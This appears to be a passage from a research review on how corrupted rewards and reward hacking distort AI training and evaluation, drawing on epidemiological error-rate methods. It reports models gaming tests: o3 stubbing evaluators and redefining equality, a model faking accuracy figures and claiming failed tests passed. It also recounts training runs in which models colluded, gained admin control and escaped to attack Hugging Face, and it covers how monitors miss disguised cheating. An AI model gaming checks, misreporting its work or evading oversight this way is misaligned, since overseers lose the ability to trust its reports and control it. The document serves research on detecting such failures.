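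An exploit rate also differs from a false-positive rate, because some exploits produce correct outputs. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found the grader's precomputed answers in an accessible file and copied them. The answers were right, so the run counted as both a success and an exploit. Whether the reward was wrong depends on whether Y means "the output is correct" or "the model did the work". In another run, R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and found that the script never opened the required trained model. It then submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures. That is a false positive under either definition of Y, and the weakness in the script existed before the run.

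Thaman also made the jobs harder while leaving the available exploits unchanged. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero went from 13.9% to 22.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%, though increases as small as Claude's could be chance. The same flaw therefore produces more error when the job is harder to do honestly, and an audit on easy jobs may understate the problem.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which tests the abilities of leading AI models, has some of the clearest examples of altered scoring. In one task, o3 redefined equality between results so that the scorer's comparison always succeeded. In another, it replaced the evaluator with a stub that always reported a perfect score. When asked to write a fast program, it looked up the answer the scorer had already computed and disabled the step that made the scorer's clock wait for the work to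 finish. The first two hacks altered the code that computed the score, while disabling the wait altered the measured time that the code took as input.

These weren't misunderstandings of the task. When METR asked o3 whether the plan for the fast program matched the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On another task, telling it not to cheat made little difference.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks it occurred in every run. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, although those tasks may also have been harder.

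METR first looked for cheating in runs with suspiciously high scores, which again selects on the observed reward. Reading every run in the affected task families turned up many more attempts, because a lot of them had failed. A failed attempt doesn't inflate any score, but it helps predict what the model will do next time.

However, METR had no version of o3 from before reinforcement learning for comparison, and o3 receives no reward for its score on these tests. METR infers that the model learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over to the tests. Rogero describes more direct evidence from a 2026 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers fine-tuned o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading algorithm would reward, then tested it where the two conflicted. It tended to do what the grader would reward, and this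 tendency grew stronger as training went on. The study measured what the model was aiming for, not how often a score was wrong.

### Environments built for cheating

Many experiments guarantee that cheating is possible, and in some it is the only way to pass. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that several studies use, changes the tests so that they contradict the task description. A program that does what the description asks will fail, so every pass is known to be a false positive obtained by cheating.

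*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains models on 103 problems with incorrect tests that reject every correct program. Sensitivity is therefore 0 and J equals minus the false-positive rate, so J is below 0 as soon as any cheat gets through. By Rad and colleagues' equation, training on such a reward should replace good answers with bad ones. The models can pass by quitting the program before the tests run, which prevents the evaluation, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs, which exploits a checker that works as written. If a model learns these tricks, that shows it can learn them when nothing else is rewarded, but it is little evidence of what the model would learn from a reward that is usually right.

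The paper's control, a version of the same environment with the loopholes closed, is more useful than the training environment by itself. If a model trained with the loopholes later behaves worse than one trained without them, practice at programming can't be the reason.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on programming tasks that allow cheating, then tested it on impossible tasks it hadn't seen. They repeated this with versions that had first received "character training", which is meant to give a model good values, and found that this training did not prevent reward hacking. They also measured performance on unaltered tasks, which helps show whether a model that cheats more has also become worse at programming.

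The rate of cheating varies widely even within one benchmark. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Qwen3.6-27B cheated on one impossible task 97% of the time and on another 41% of the time, usually by editing the test.

Their main experiment is closer to a controlled trial than a comparison of finished models can be. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that grows stronger as a task goes badly, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. Subtracting a moderate amount cut cheating on the first task from 97% to 39%, and adding the same amount on the second raised it from 41% to 87%. This is good evidence for the arrow from A to U_Y, because the researchers changed only the agent and kept the task and tests the same. It doesn't show that training created the dependence. Less cheating also doesn't always mean more honesty.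 When the researchers subtracted twice as much, cheating on the first task fell to zero, but in 13 of 20 runs the model kept reporting that failed tests had passed.

Real tests seldom contradict their own instructions, and real agents can't always edit the tests. The rate of cheating in one of these environments depends on how easily a model can cheat there and how much reward it gets for honest work, so the rate can't be applied directly to ordinary training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that as models become more capable, they move from exploiting surface features such as length to exploiting the evaluator, and finally the tests and tools around it. The experiments here show most of these kinds of exploitation, but in different models under different conditions, so they can't confirm the order.

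### When a model supplies the truth

Outside puzzles and impossible tests, researchers often use another language model to judge whether an agent cheated. Khalifa and colleagues did this to test whether cheating learned on Countdown carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The models had access to some of the tests, and a monitoring model checked for solutions that simply copied the expected outputs. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share it flagged rose from 4% to 41% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

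The monitor's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, with Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance). If the monitor's error rates were the same before and after training, they would only shrink or stretch the rise, as in any comparison with a fixed J. But training may also change how easy the cheating is to recognise, since a model that learns to copy outputs crudely is easier to catch than one that hides the copying. In that case, the monitor's own error would be differential too.

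The same problem could make a bad remedy look good. Suppose a model cheats on 40 of 100 tasks and a monitor catches the cheating on 36. Designers penalise whatever the monitor catches, and afterwards the model cheats on 30 tasks but the monitor catches only 6. Detected cheating has fallen by 83%, but actual cheating has fallen by only 25%. METR warns that if blatant reward hacking disappeared, researchers would need to look harder before concluding that the problem was solved.

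METR had people review the runs that its detection methods flagged, which catches false alarms but not missed cases. It also compared two methods, a monitor and a search for high scores, on the same set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases, the monitor alone found two more, and the search alone found one more. Epidemiologists use such overlaps to estimate how many cases were missed altogether. If the two methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found. But the counts are very small, and independence is doubtful because a subtle case is probably hard for both methods to detect.

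Model judgements also depend on what the auditor counts as cheating. Rogero describes a June 2026 audit by the software company Cursor, in which a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The auditing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Many of those successes may be genuine if the aim is a repaired program, but most are false positives if the aim is to measure skill. For that purpose, the benchmark's specificity is poor even though its tests ran correctly.

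### Incidents without a denominator

The most alarming cases are often reported as single incidents. Rogero recounts how OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later had administrator control. After OpenAI patched the holes and continued training, the models found another way to communicate, broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. An epidemiologist would call this a case report. It shows that such behavior can happen and how, but calculating an error rate also requires the number of runs in which the models could have done the same and didn't.

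Even a proper rate can mislead when it doesn't account for how much opportunity there was to cheat. Rogero also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of runs on an early version of one METR benchmark, and that Transluce, a research group, found severe misbehaviour in nearly 2% of transcripts from one collection of real coding sessions. These figures don't show that models cheat forty times as often in tests as in ordinary use, because the first includes attempts, the second includes only severe cases, and many of the real sessions may have offered little to gain from cheating.

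*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises against pooling such rates. It says that a report should state what it counts, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers decided that something was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. A team that tests a model before and after training, with the loophole both open and closed, can separate what training changed from what the environment allowed. Closing the loophole should remove any gain in the score that came only from cheating and leave any real improvement.

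## Can the true reward be recovered from corrupted rewards alone?

In the before-and-after experiments, researchers could measure a checker's errors because they had a better measurement, such as the original puzzle or a stricter set of tests. An agent in training usually has only its rewards. If some of them are wrong, the agent can't work out the true ones without further assumptions, and neither can anyone else who sees only those rewards. Several kinds of assumption would be enough, but most become doubtful when the agent itself causes the errors.

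### The corrupt reward decision process

The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues that introduced the shower robot also proves this negative result. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward in each state. In the extended version, the true reward Y(s) is what the agent deserves in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. A corruption function C_s turns it into the observed reward:

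Y*(s) = C_s(Y(s))

C_s turns every reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works. The agent knows which state it is in and sees Y*, but not Y or C.

An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an ideal agent that knows everything about the environment, including which rewards are corrupt. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all environments the designers consider possible.

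The corruption depends only on the state, but the agent chooses its states, so the error is differential. A robot idling in a dirty corridor or in the shower has a true reward of 0, but it receives 1 in the shower and 0 in the corridor. The observed reward therefore depends on the policy even when the true reward is the same. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's actions change the corruption function itself.

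### Two worlds with the same rewards

They prove in their No Free Lunch theorem that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs every environment with a second one, in which the true reward is 1 − Y(s) and the corruption function turns a reward x into C_s(1 − x). The two changes cancel, so the observed reward is still C_s(Y(s)). An agent therefore sees the same thing in both environments and behaves the same way.

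Suppose the agent collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original environment. It then collects t − G in the mirror image. Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the original and m the least. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror image is t − m, so the agent's regrets are

original: M − G

mirror image: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original environment. Choosing the original environment to make this regret as large as possible gives the theorem.

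For example, suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 both for cleaning and for standing in the shower. In one possible world, the true reward is 1 for cleaning and 0 for the shower. In the other, these values are swapped. Over 100 steps, a robot that spends k steps in the shower and the rest cleaning loses k reward in the first world and 100 − k in the second. It minimizes its worst-case loss by dividing its time equally, which loses 50 in either world.

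People find the first world far more plausible because they know water damages sensors, but that knowledge doesn't come from the rewards. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, since allowing every possible corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to specify that connection.

### An agent that suspects its rewards

An agent could treat its reward as evidence about the true reward instead of as the quantity to maximise. Everitt and colleagues test this under the same favourable conditions they use for their simple quantilising agent, with few corrupt states and many high rewards.

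The agent is Bayesian, so it starts with beliefs about which environments are likely and updates them as it observes rewards. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward. But if n states are open to corruption and at least two of them may be corrupt, there are sets of possible environments in which its long-run regret reaches 1 − 1/n per step. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

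After exploring every state, the Bayesian agent normally prefers one of them. The proof constructs another environment with the same observed rewards, in which the preferred state has the lowest true reward and a state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. This requires only two corrupt states. The agent cannot distinguish the two environments, so it stays in its preferred state permanently.

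This is a worst-case result, and an agent with accurate beliefs could still do well on average. But corrupt states may not be distributed at random. In the shower and boat examples, they were the states the agent preferred.

Limiting the share of corrupt rewards does more to help recover the true reward than limiting the number of corrupt states. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes that each reward is corrupt with a small probability, whatever the agent does. It constructs two problems that have different true rewards but look identical after corruption. With pass-or-fail rewards and 10% corruption, for instance, true success rates of 0.50 and 0.61 can both appear as 0.55. The ambiguity is limited because 90% of the rewards are right. If only the number of corrupt states is limited, an agent may be able to settle in one of them, and all its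 rewards may then be wrong.

### Counting the unknowns

Epidemiologists face the same problem with diagnostic tests. When a checker passes or fails each task, the observed success rate depends on the true success rate and on the checker's sensitivity and specificity. These three values are all unknown, and very different combinations of them can produce the same observed rate.

| True success rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed success rate |
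|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

The last row is the second row with successes and failures swapped, as in the No Free Lunch theorem. Assuming that J is above 0 rules out the last row but leaves the other three.

Machine-learning researchers face this problem when they train classifiers on unreliable labels. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that with more data, researchers can accurately estimate how the noisy labels are distributed, but several combinations of true labels and noise rates fit that distribution equally well.

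Adding tests helps because their results can be compared. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) counts the knowns and unknowns when the same people take R tests. If the tests' errors are independent given the true disease state, there are 2R + 1 unknowns, which are two error rates per test and the share of people with the disease. The results provide 2^R − 1 independent proportions. One test provides 1 proportion for 3 unknowns, two tests provide 3 for 5, and three tests provide 7 for 7.

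### Observing a state from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues also add measurements by letting an agent learn about the reward of one state while in another. The robot could go to the kitchen and ask a person there whether standing in the shower is worth anything. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so observations from other states can't reveal that the reward is inflated.

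The crucial assumption is that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is asking about. The shower may garble everything the robot hears there, but it doesn't affect what the robot hears in the kitchen. The agent can then learn the true reward of a state in either of two ways:

- It observes the state from a place that the designers have made safe, such as the laboratory.
- It observes the state from more than 2q places, when at most q are corrupt, and takes the majority answer. At most q answers can be wrong, so the correct ones outnumber them.

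The paper illustrates this with two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. The pairs below give the rewards of the first and second states, with a question mark for a reward the agent can't see.

| | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Agent that sees both rewards | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

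The second agent can be certain because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. Two observations were enough only because they agreed. If they had disagreed, the agent would have needed a third to know which to believe, as the rule of more than 2q implies.

Everitt and colleagues think agents could realistically meet these conditions by learning from stories, which can describe any state, or from occasional careful evaluations by people. Watching a person act is less reliable, because their actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. A later training method, decoupled approval, applies a related idea to human feedback.

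The assumption suits faulty sensors better than mistaken people. If a person wrongly believes that the robot cleans the shower while it stands there, the robot will get the same wrong answer in the kitchen, the hall and the garden. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't tell a world without corruption from one where every state is corrupted consistently. The designers must also have some independent reason to believe that q is small.

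### Several imperfect checkers

Hui and Walter's method requires neither a perfect test nor known error rates. It uses two tests in two populations with different rates of the disease. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the two tests' errors must be independent given the true disease state. This gives six unknowns and six observed proportions, but the equations have two mirror-image solutions. Researchers choose between them by assuming that J is above 0 for a test they already use.

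Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In a separate check on 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The estimates agree well with this check, even though both tests are skin tests and Hui and Walter consider independent errors most reasonable to assume for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

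A designer could replace the two skin tests with two checkers, but choosing the populations is harder. If one population is the work of an honest policy and the other the work of a tampering policy, the method assumes that the checkers have the same error rates on both, and so that tampering doesn't change those rates. The designer could instead use easy and hard tasks done by a single policy, but checkers often have different error rates on different kinds of task.

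Three checkers avoid this problem because one population is enough. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for this case from how strongly the results are associated, in pairs and all together. Let c_12 be the covariance between the results of checkers 1 and 2, which measures how far they pass the same tasks more often than chance would predict. Let k be the corresponding three-way quantity, the average product of the three results' deviations from their means. If the errors are independent given the true outcome, then

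c_12 = p(1 − p) J_1 J_2

k = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) J_1 J_2 J_3

and the checkers' accuracies cancel in the ratio

k² / (c_12 c_13 c_23) = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p)).

Everything on the left is observable. For example, a ratio of 0.76 means that the true success rate p is either 0.70 or 0.30. Assuming that J is above 0 for one of the checkers determines which value is correct. The designer can do this separately for each policy, so the method works even if the error rates differ between policies.

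The method fails if one checker passes everything, because that checker's J is then 0 and its results are unrelated to the others'. The rewritten Countdown tests passed nearly everything.

Asking one language model to rate the same answer repeatedly is an easy way to get more ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) presents a statistical model of such ratings that requires only that J is above 0. The smallest language model it tested accepted 78.6% of wrong answers in one setting, with a J of about 0.09. A majority vote would make that language model worse at rejecting wrong answers, because voting helps only when a rater is right more than half the time on both correct and wrong answers. The paper also finds that the size of J determines how well the true labels can be recovered, so a J barely above 0 is of little use.

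### Proxies for something hidden

A proxy is an observed variable that carries information about a hidden one. Much of the theory of proxies concerns a hidden confounder, which is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Suppose users give their harder jobs to one of two coding agents, and the only record of difficulty is a label that is sometimes wrong. Comparing the agents on jobs with the same label doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty.

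Pearl (2010), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, shows that knowing the label's error rates is enough to remove it. Let ε be the share of hard jobs with the label "easy" and δ the share of easy jobs with the label "hard". Among jobs with the same agent and the same result, if h* is the share with the label "hard", the share that are truly hard is

h = (h* − δ) / (1 − ε − δ).

If 26% of one agent's successes are labeled "hard" and both error rates are 10%, the true share is 20%. Repeating this calculation for every combination of agent and result reconstructs the data that perfect labels would have given, although it doesn't show whether a particular job was hard. The error rates can differ between combinations, as long as the researcher knows each one.

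The correction makes estimates noisier, and it introduces bias if the assumed error rates are wrong. Sometimes we can tell that the rates are wrong because the result is impossible. For example, if only 5% of the jobs had the label "hard", the formula would give a negative share.

The same algebra works for a mismeasured outcome, but the designer needs error rates from a source such as validation data. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of behaviour it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another.

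Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, show when proxies can replace outside information about the error rates. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen explain in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) that this works with two proxies if they are informative enough and independent of each other given the confounder, and if one of them is also independent of the outcome given the confounder. The observed outcome then serves, in effect, as a further measurement of the confounder. Miao and colleagues weaken these conditions and show that the causal effect can be identifiable even when the proxies' error rates aren't.

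With a corrupted reward, however, the outcome is hidden, so it can't help in this way. Designers can often prevent confounding by assigning jobs at random, but random assignment doesn't show which jobs succeeded.

Guo, Ghassami and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes*, handle this harder case with three proxies for the outcome. All three may be biased, and their errors may depend on the treatment. The method therefore allows the arrow from A to U_Y, which makes it the closest match to tampering among these methods. It requires the proxies to be independent of one another given the true outcome, the treatment and any recorded confounders.

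The data then separate the cases under each treatment into groups with different true outcomes, but don't show which outcome each group has. For pass-or-fail rewards, the designer needs to know that a particular checker passes successes more often than failures under every policy. Guo and colleagues tested their estimators only in simulations.

### When the checkers share a weakness

Tampering can easily violate the independence assumption, because one act of tampering can fool several checkers. Suppose a policy succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks and, on 30 of its 60 failures, doctors the log so that the work looks successful. Three checkers read the log, and each passes 90% of the work that looks successful and 10% of the rest.

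An honest policy with a success rate of 0.70, scored by three checkers whose sensitivity and specificity are 0.90, would produce exactly the same data. The three-checker method will therefore give those figures, although the true success rate is 0.40 and the true specificity is 0.50. Adding more tasks won't help, and neither will adding more checkers that read the same log. The majority vote over more than 2q places fails for the same reason if the agent gets its information from the same log in every place.

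Replacing one of the three with a better checker doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the third checker runs the program and has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. The estimated success rate is still 0.70. The two log readers still appear to be 90% accurate, and the third checker's sensitivity appears to be only 0.56, because it often rejects work that the other two pass. The method therefore attributes the disagreement to errors by the only checker that the agent didn't fool. With two checkers of each type, the designer could notice that the pairs disagree, but couldn't tell from the results alone which pair to trust.

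These methods are called latent class models because they sort cases into hidden groups. In this example the groups are "looks successful" and "looks unsuccessful", but the method treats them as success and failure. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, explains why this kind of error tends to make the tests look more accurate than they are. If the results depend on the truth only through the hidden group, and each test appears no worse than guessing, the estimated error rates can't exceed the true ones.

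Two of Spencer's examples compare the estimates with a trusted standard. For three hearing tests given to 666 people, the estimated false-positive rates were 13%, 13% and 31%, but the true rates were 40%, 36% and 54%. The second example is closer to an agent that reports on itself. Researchers asked 954 university graduates about bad grades in three ways and checked the official records. The model estimated that 2%, 45% and 1% of those with bad grades failed to report them on the three questions, but the records showed 26%, 59% and 25%. Graduates who hid a bad grade in one answer probably hid it in others too, which made their answers look reliable.

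Language models used as judges also make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided only as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that these judges share training data and often belong to the same model families. For similar reasons, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption and gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. Training against a panel of such judges could make the problem worse, since a policy gets the most reward from mistakes that all the judges make.

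### One verified record

An agent with enough information to identify corruption still has to use that information correctly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether language models do so in a simple game. One of two options pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each round. The reports are accurate for the first four rounds. After that, the options may swap values, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, both may happen, or neither.

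The models had to determine whether the scorekeeper was honest. They could not do this from the reports alone, because an honest scorekeeper would produce exactly the same reports after a swap as a lying one would without a swap, as in the No Free Lunch theorem. Nik Khah then added one verified record, which gave the true result of a single round next to the scorekeeper's report. Under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, so this record was enough to determine whether the scorekeeper was honest.

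| Model | Lying scorekeepers caught | Honest ones cleared, nothing had changed | Honest ones cleared, options had swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93–94% | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 62% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6% | 74% | 52% |

The 72-billion-parameter model caught every lying scorekeeper but called honest ones liars in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed. That 38% is the most reliable of the high false-alarm rates. The same model got all of these cases right when the prompt stated the answer, so its errors did not come from misunderstanding the question. Read strictly, the rules that Nik Khah fixed in advance discount this model's result for swapped options and both Llama results for honest scorekeepers.

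Irrelevant details also affected the verdicts. The Qwen models were more likely to accuse an honest scorekeeper if the record was for the sixth round instead of the fifth. Llama's verdicts depended more on which letter stood for "honest".

As a diagnostic test for lying, the 72B model has a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.62 when the options haven't swapped. If one scorekeeper in ten lied, only about 22% of its positive results would be correct. An agent that acted on the false positives would reverse correct rewards.

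The models often didn't act on their verdicts, though. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked which of two new options won. In games where the Qwen models had correctly said that the scorekeeper always reported the opposite of the true result, they still chose, more than 80% of the time, the option it had reported as winning.

These models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. They also had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, and Nik Khah notes that a model allowed to reason might clear honest scorekeepers more often. So the experiment is weak evidence of how well a current agent would do if it could reason before answering.

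The game also makes diagnosis easier than it would be in practice, because one honest report after the fourth round proves that all the others are honest. An agent that tampered only with rewards nobody verified would pass this check every time.

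## Do corrections based on known error rates work for rewards?

With enough verified records, a designer can estimate how often a checker passes failures and rejects successes, then use those error rates to estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Epidemiologists have a standard formula for this, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for screening tests in 1978. It works for rewards only if the error rates come from the policy that the designer is scoring. Even the right error rates may not be enough during training.

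### Working back to the true rate

If a policy's true success rate is p, its observed rate is q = (1 − Sp) + Jp. Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by J gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / J

The honest policy in the earlier example scored 0.66 with a checker whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90, so J was 0.80. The formula gives (0.66 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.70, which is the policy's true success rate.

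Dividing by J also magnifies any chance error in q. With n tasks and known error rates, the variance of the estimate is q(1 − q) / (nJ²). When J is 0.1, the designer needs 100 times as many tasks to estimate p as precisely as q. When J is 0, the formula fails because q carries no information about p.

The error rates are usually estimates too, which adds uncertainty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had compared such a test with a laboratory standard and found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because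 the validation study included only 32 people without HIV. The test wrongly flagged one of them, and if it had flagged two, the corrected prevalence would have been about −1%.

An impossible result like that suggests that the assumed error rates may be wrong, as it did with Pearl's correction for wrong difficulty labels. One possible reason, which Edwards and colleagues note, is that the people in the validation study may differ from those in the survey. The rates can also be wrong when the result is possible. To compare exposed with unexposed people, Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to each group separately, using each group's own sensitivity and specificity unless the error is nondifferential.

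### Correcting a model judge's scores

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that judge other models' answers. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that. To correct this, people label a calibration set (another name for validation data), and the designer uses it to estimate the judge's error rates. To reduce the number of labels needed, Lee and colleagues suggest that people first label about ten correct and ten wrong answers. The designer then assigns most of the remaining labels to whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty.

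They show that the correction still works when the calibration set has a different mix of answers from the test set, such as a larger share of wrong ones, as long as the judge's error is nondifferential. Under that condition, one set of labels can be reused for any number of models, which greatly reduces the labeling needed.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is an alternative that doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. The judge scores every answer, people grade a random sample of the same model's answers, and the designer subtracts the judge's average error in the sample:

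estimate = judge's average score − average of (judge's score − human grade) in the sample

Suppose the judge passes 74% of all answers and 74% of the sample, but people pass only 40% of the sample. The judge's pass rate in the sample is 34 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all answers is 40%. It doesn't matter why the judge made its mistakes or which answers it made them on, as long as the sample is random and the human grades are right.

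A tuned version called PPI++ starts from the human grades and adjusts them with the judge's scores:

estimate = average human grade + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average in the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to minimize the variance. If the judge is poor, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the average human grade.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, even plain PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. In the paper's simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

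They also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, using human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which covers most of the possible range, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. But the labelled samples contained only 41 to 49 comparisons, and the usual formula gives intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from that many human labels alone, so the judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added almost no precision.

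### Error rates borrowed from another policy

The tampering policy in the earlier example succeeded on 40% of tasks but scored 0.74, because it raised the checker's sensitivity to 0.95 and cut its specificity to 0.40. A designer who had measured the checker only on the honest policy might apply the error rates from that policy to both.

| Error rates used | Honest policy | Tampering policy |
|---|---|---|
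| None (observed rate) | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| The honest policy's rates for both | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Each policy's own rates | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Correcting with borrowed error rates makes the estimate for the tampering policy worse than leaving it uncorrected, and widens the policy's false lead from 0.08 to 0.10. When two policies are corrected with the same error rates, the difference between their corrected scores is (q_a − q_b) / J. As long as J is above 0, the correction can widen the gap but never reverse it, so if the raw scores put the wrong policy first, the corrected scores will too, by a larger margin.

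Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the mistake. If a designer corrects policy a with error rates from policy b, the bias in large samples is

[p_a (Se_a − Se_b) − (1 − p_a)(Sp_a − Sp_b)] / J_b

For the tampering policy, this is (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.50) / 0.80 = 0.40, which equals the difference between 0.40 and 0.80. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the calibration data come from another model. Fiedler shows that λ must then equal 1/J to remove the judge's bias, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

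In Fiedler's simulations, one model was truly 5 points more accurate than another. One set of simulations held J at 0.3 for the first model and gradually raised it for the second. By the time J differed by 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed fairly accurate throughout. In another set, J differed by only 0.05, but the shared correction's intervals contained the true difference less often than they should have, even at moderate values of J.

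Real models can differ by much more than that. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right answer. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, mainly because the judge rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but hardly any of Qwen's. Fiedler used Qwen's error rates for the shared correction.

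| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |
| True difference | 0.048 | |

The score already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made it more than twice as wrong. Using each model's own rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right with half as many labels per model, but it overstated the lead by a factor of three. With such a poor judge, it relies mostly on the human-labelled questions, so the overstatement may be because Gemma did better on those than on the rest. Neither model had trained against this judge, so differential error of this size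 can occur without tampering.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the values differ before sharing error rates across models. This is sensible, but a shared correction can still be wrong when the check passes. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, a second judge had a J of 0.64 for Gemma and 0.67 for Qwen, a difference well within chance. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 0.057, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

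J can also stay the same while a policy tampers. Suppose a policy makes a checker more lenient about everything, so that its sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.98 and its specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.82. J is 0.80 before and after, but by Fiedler's formula, correcting with the old error rates now overstates the policy's success rate by 0.10. A designer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

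### Correcting rewards during training

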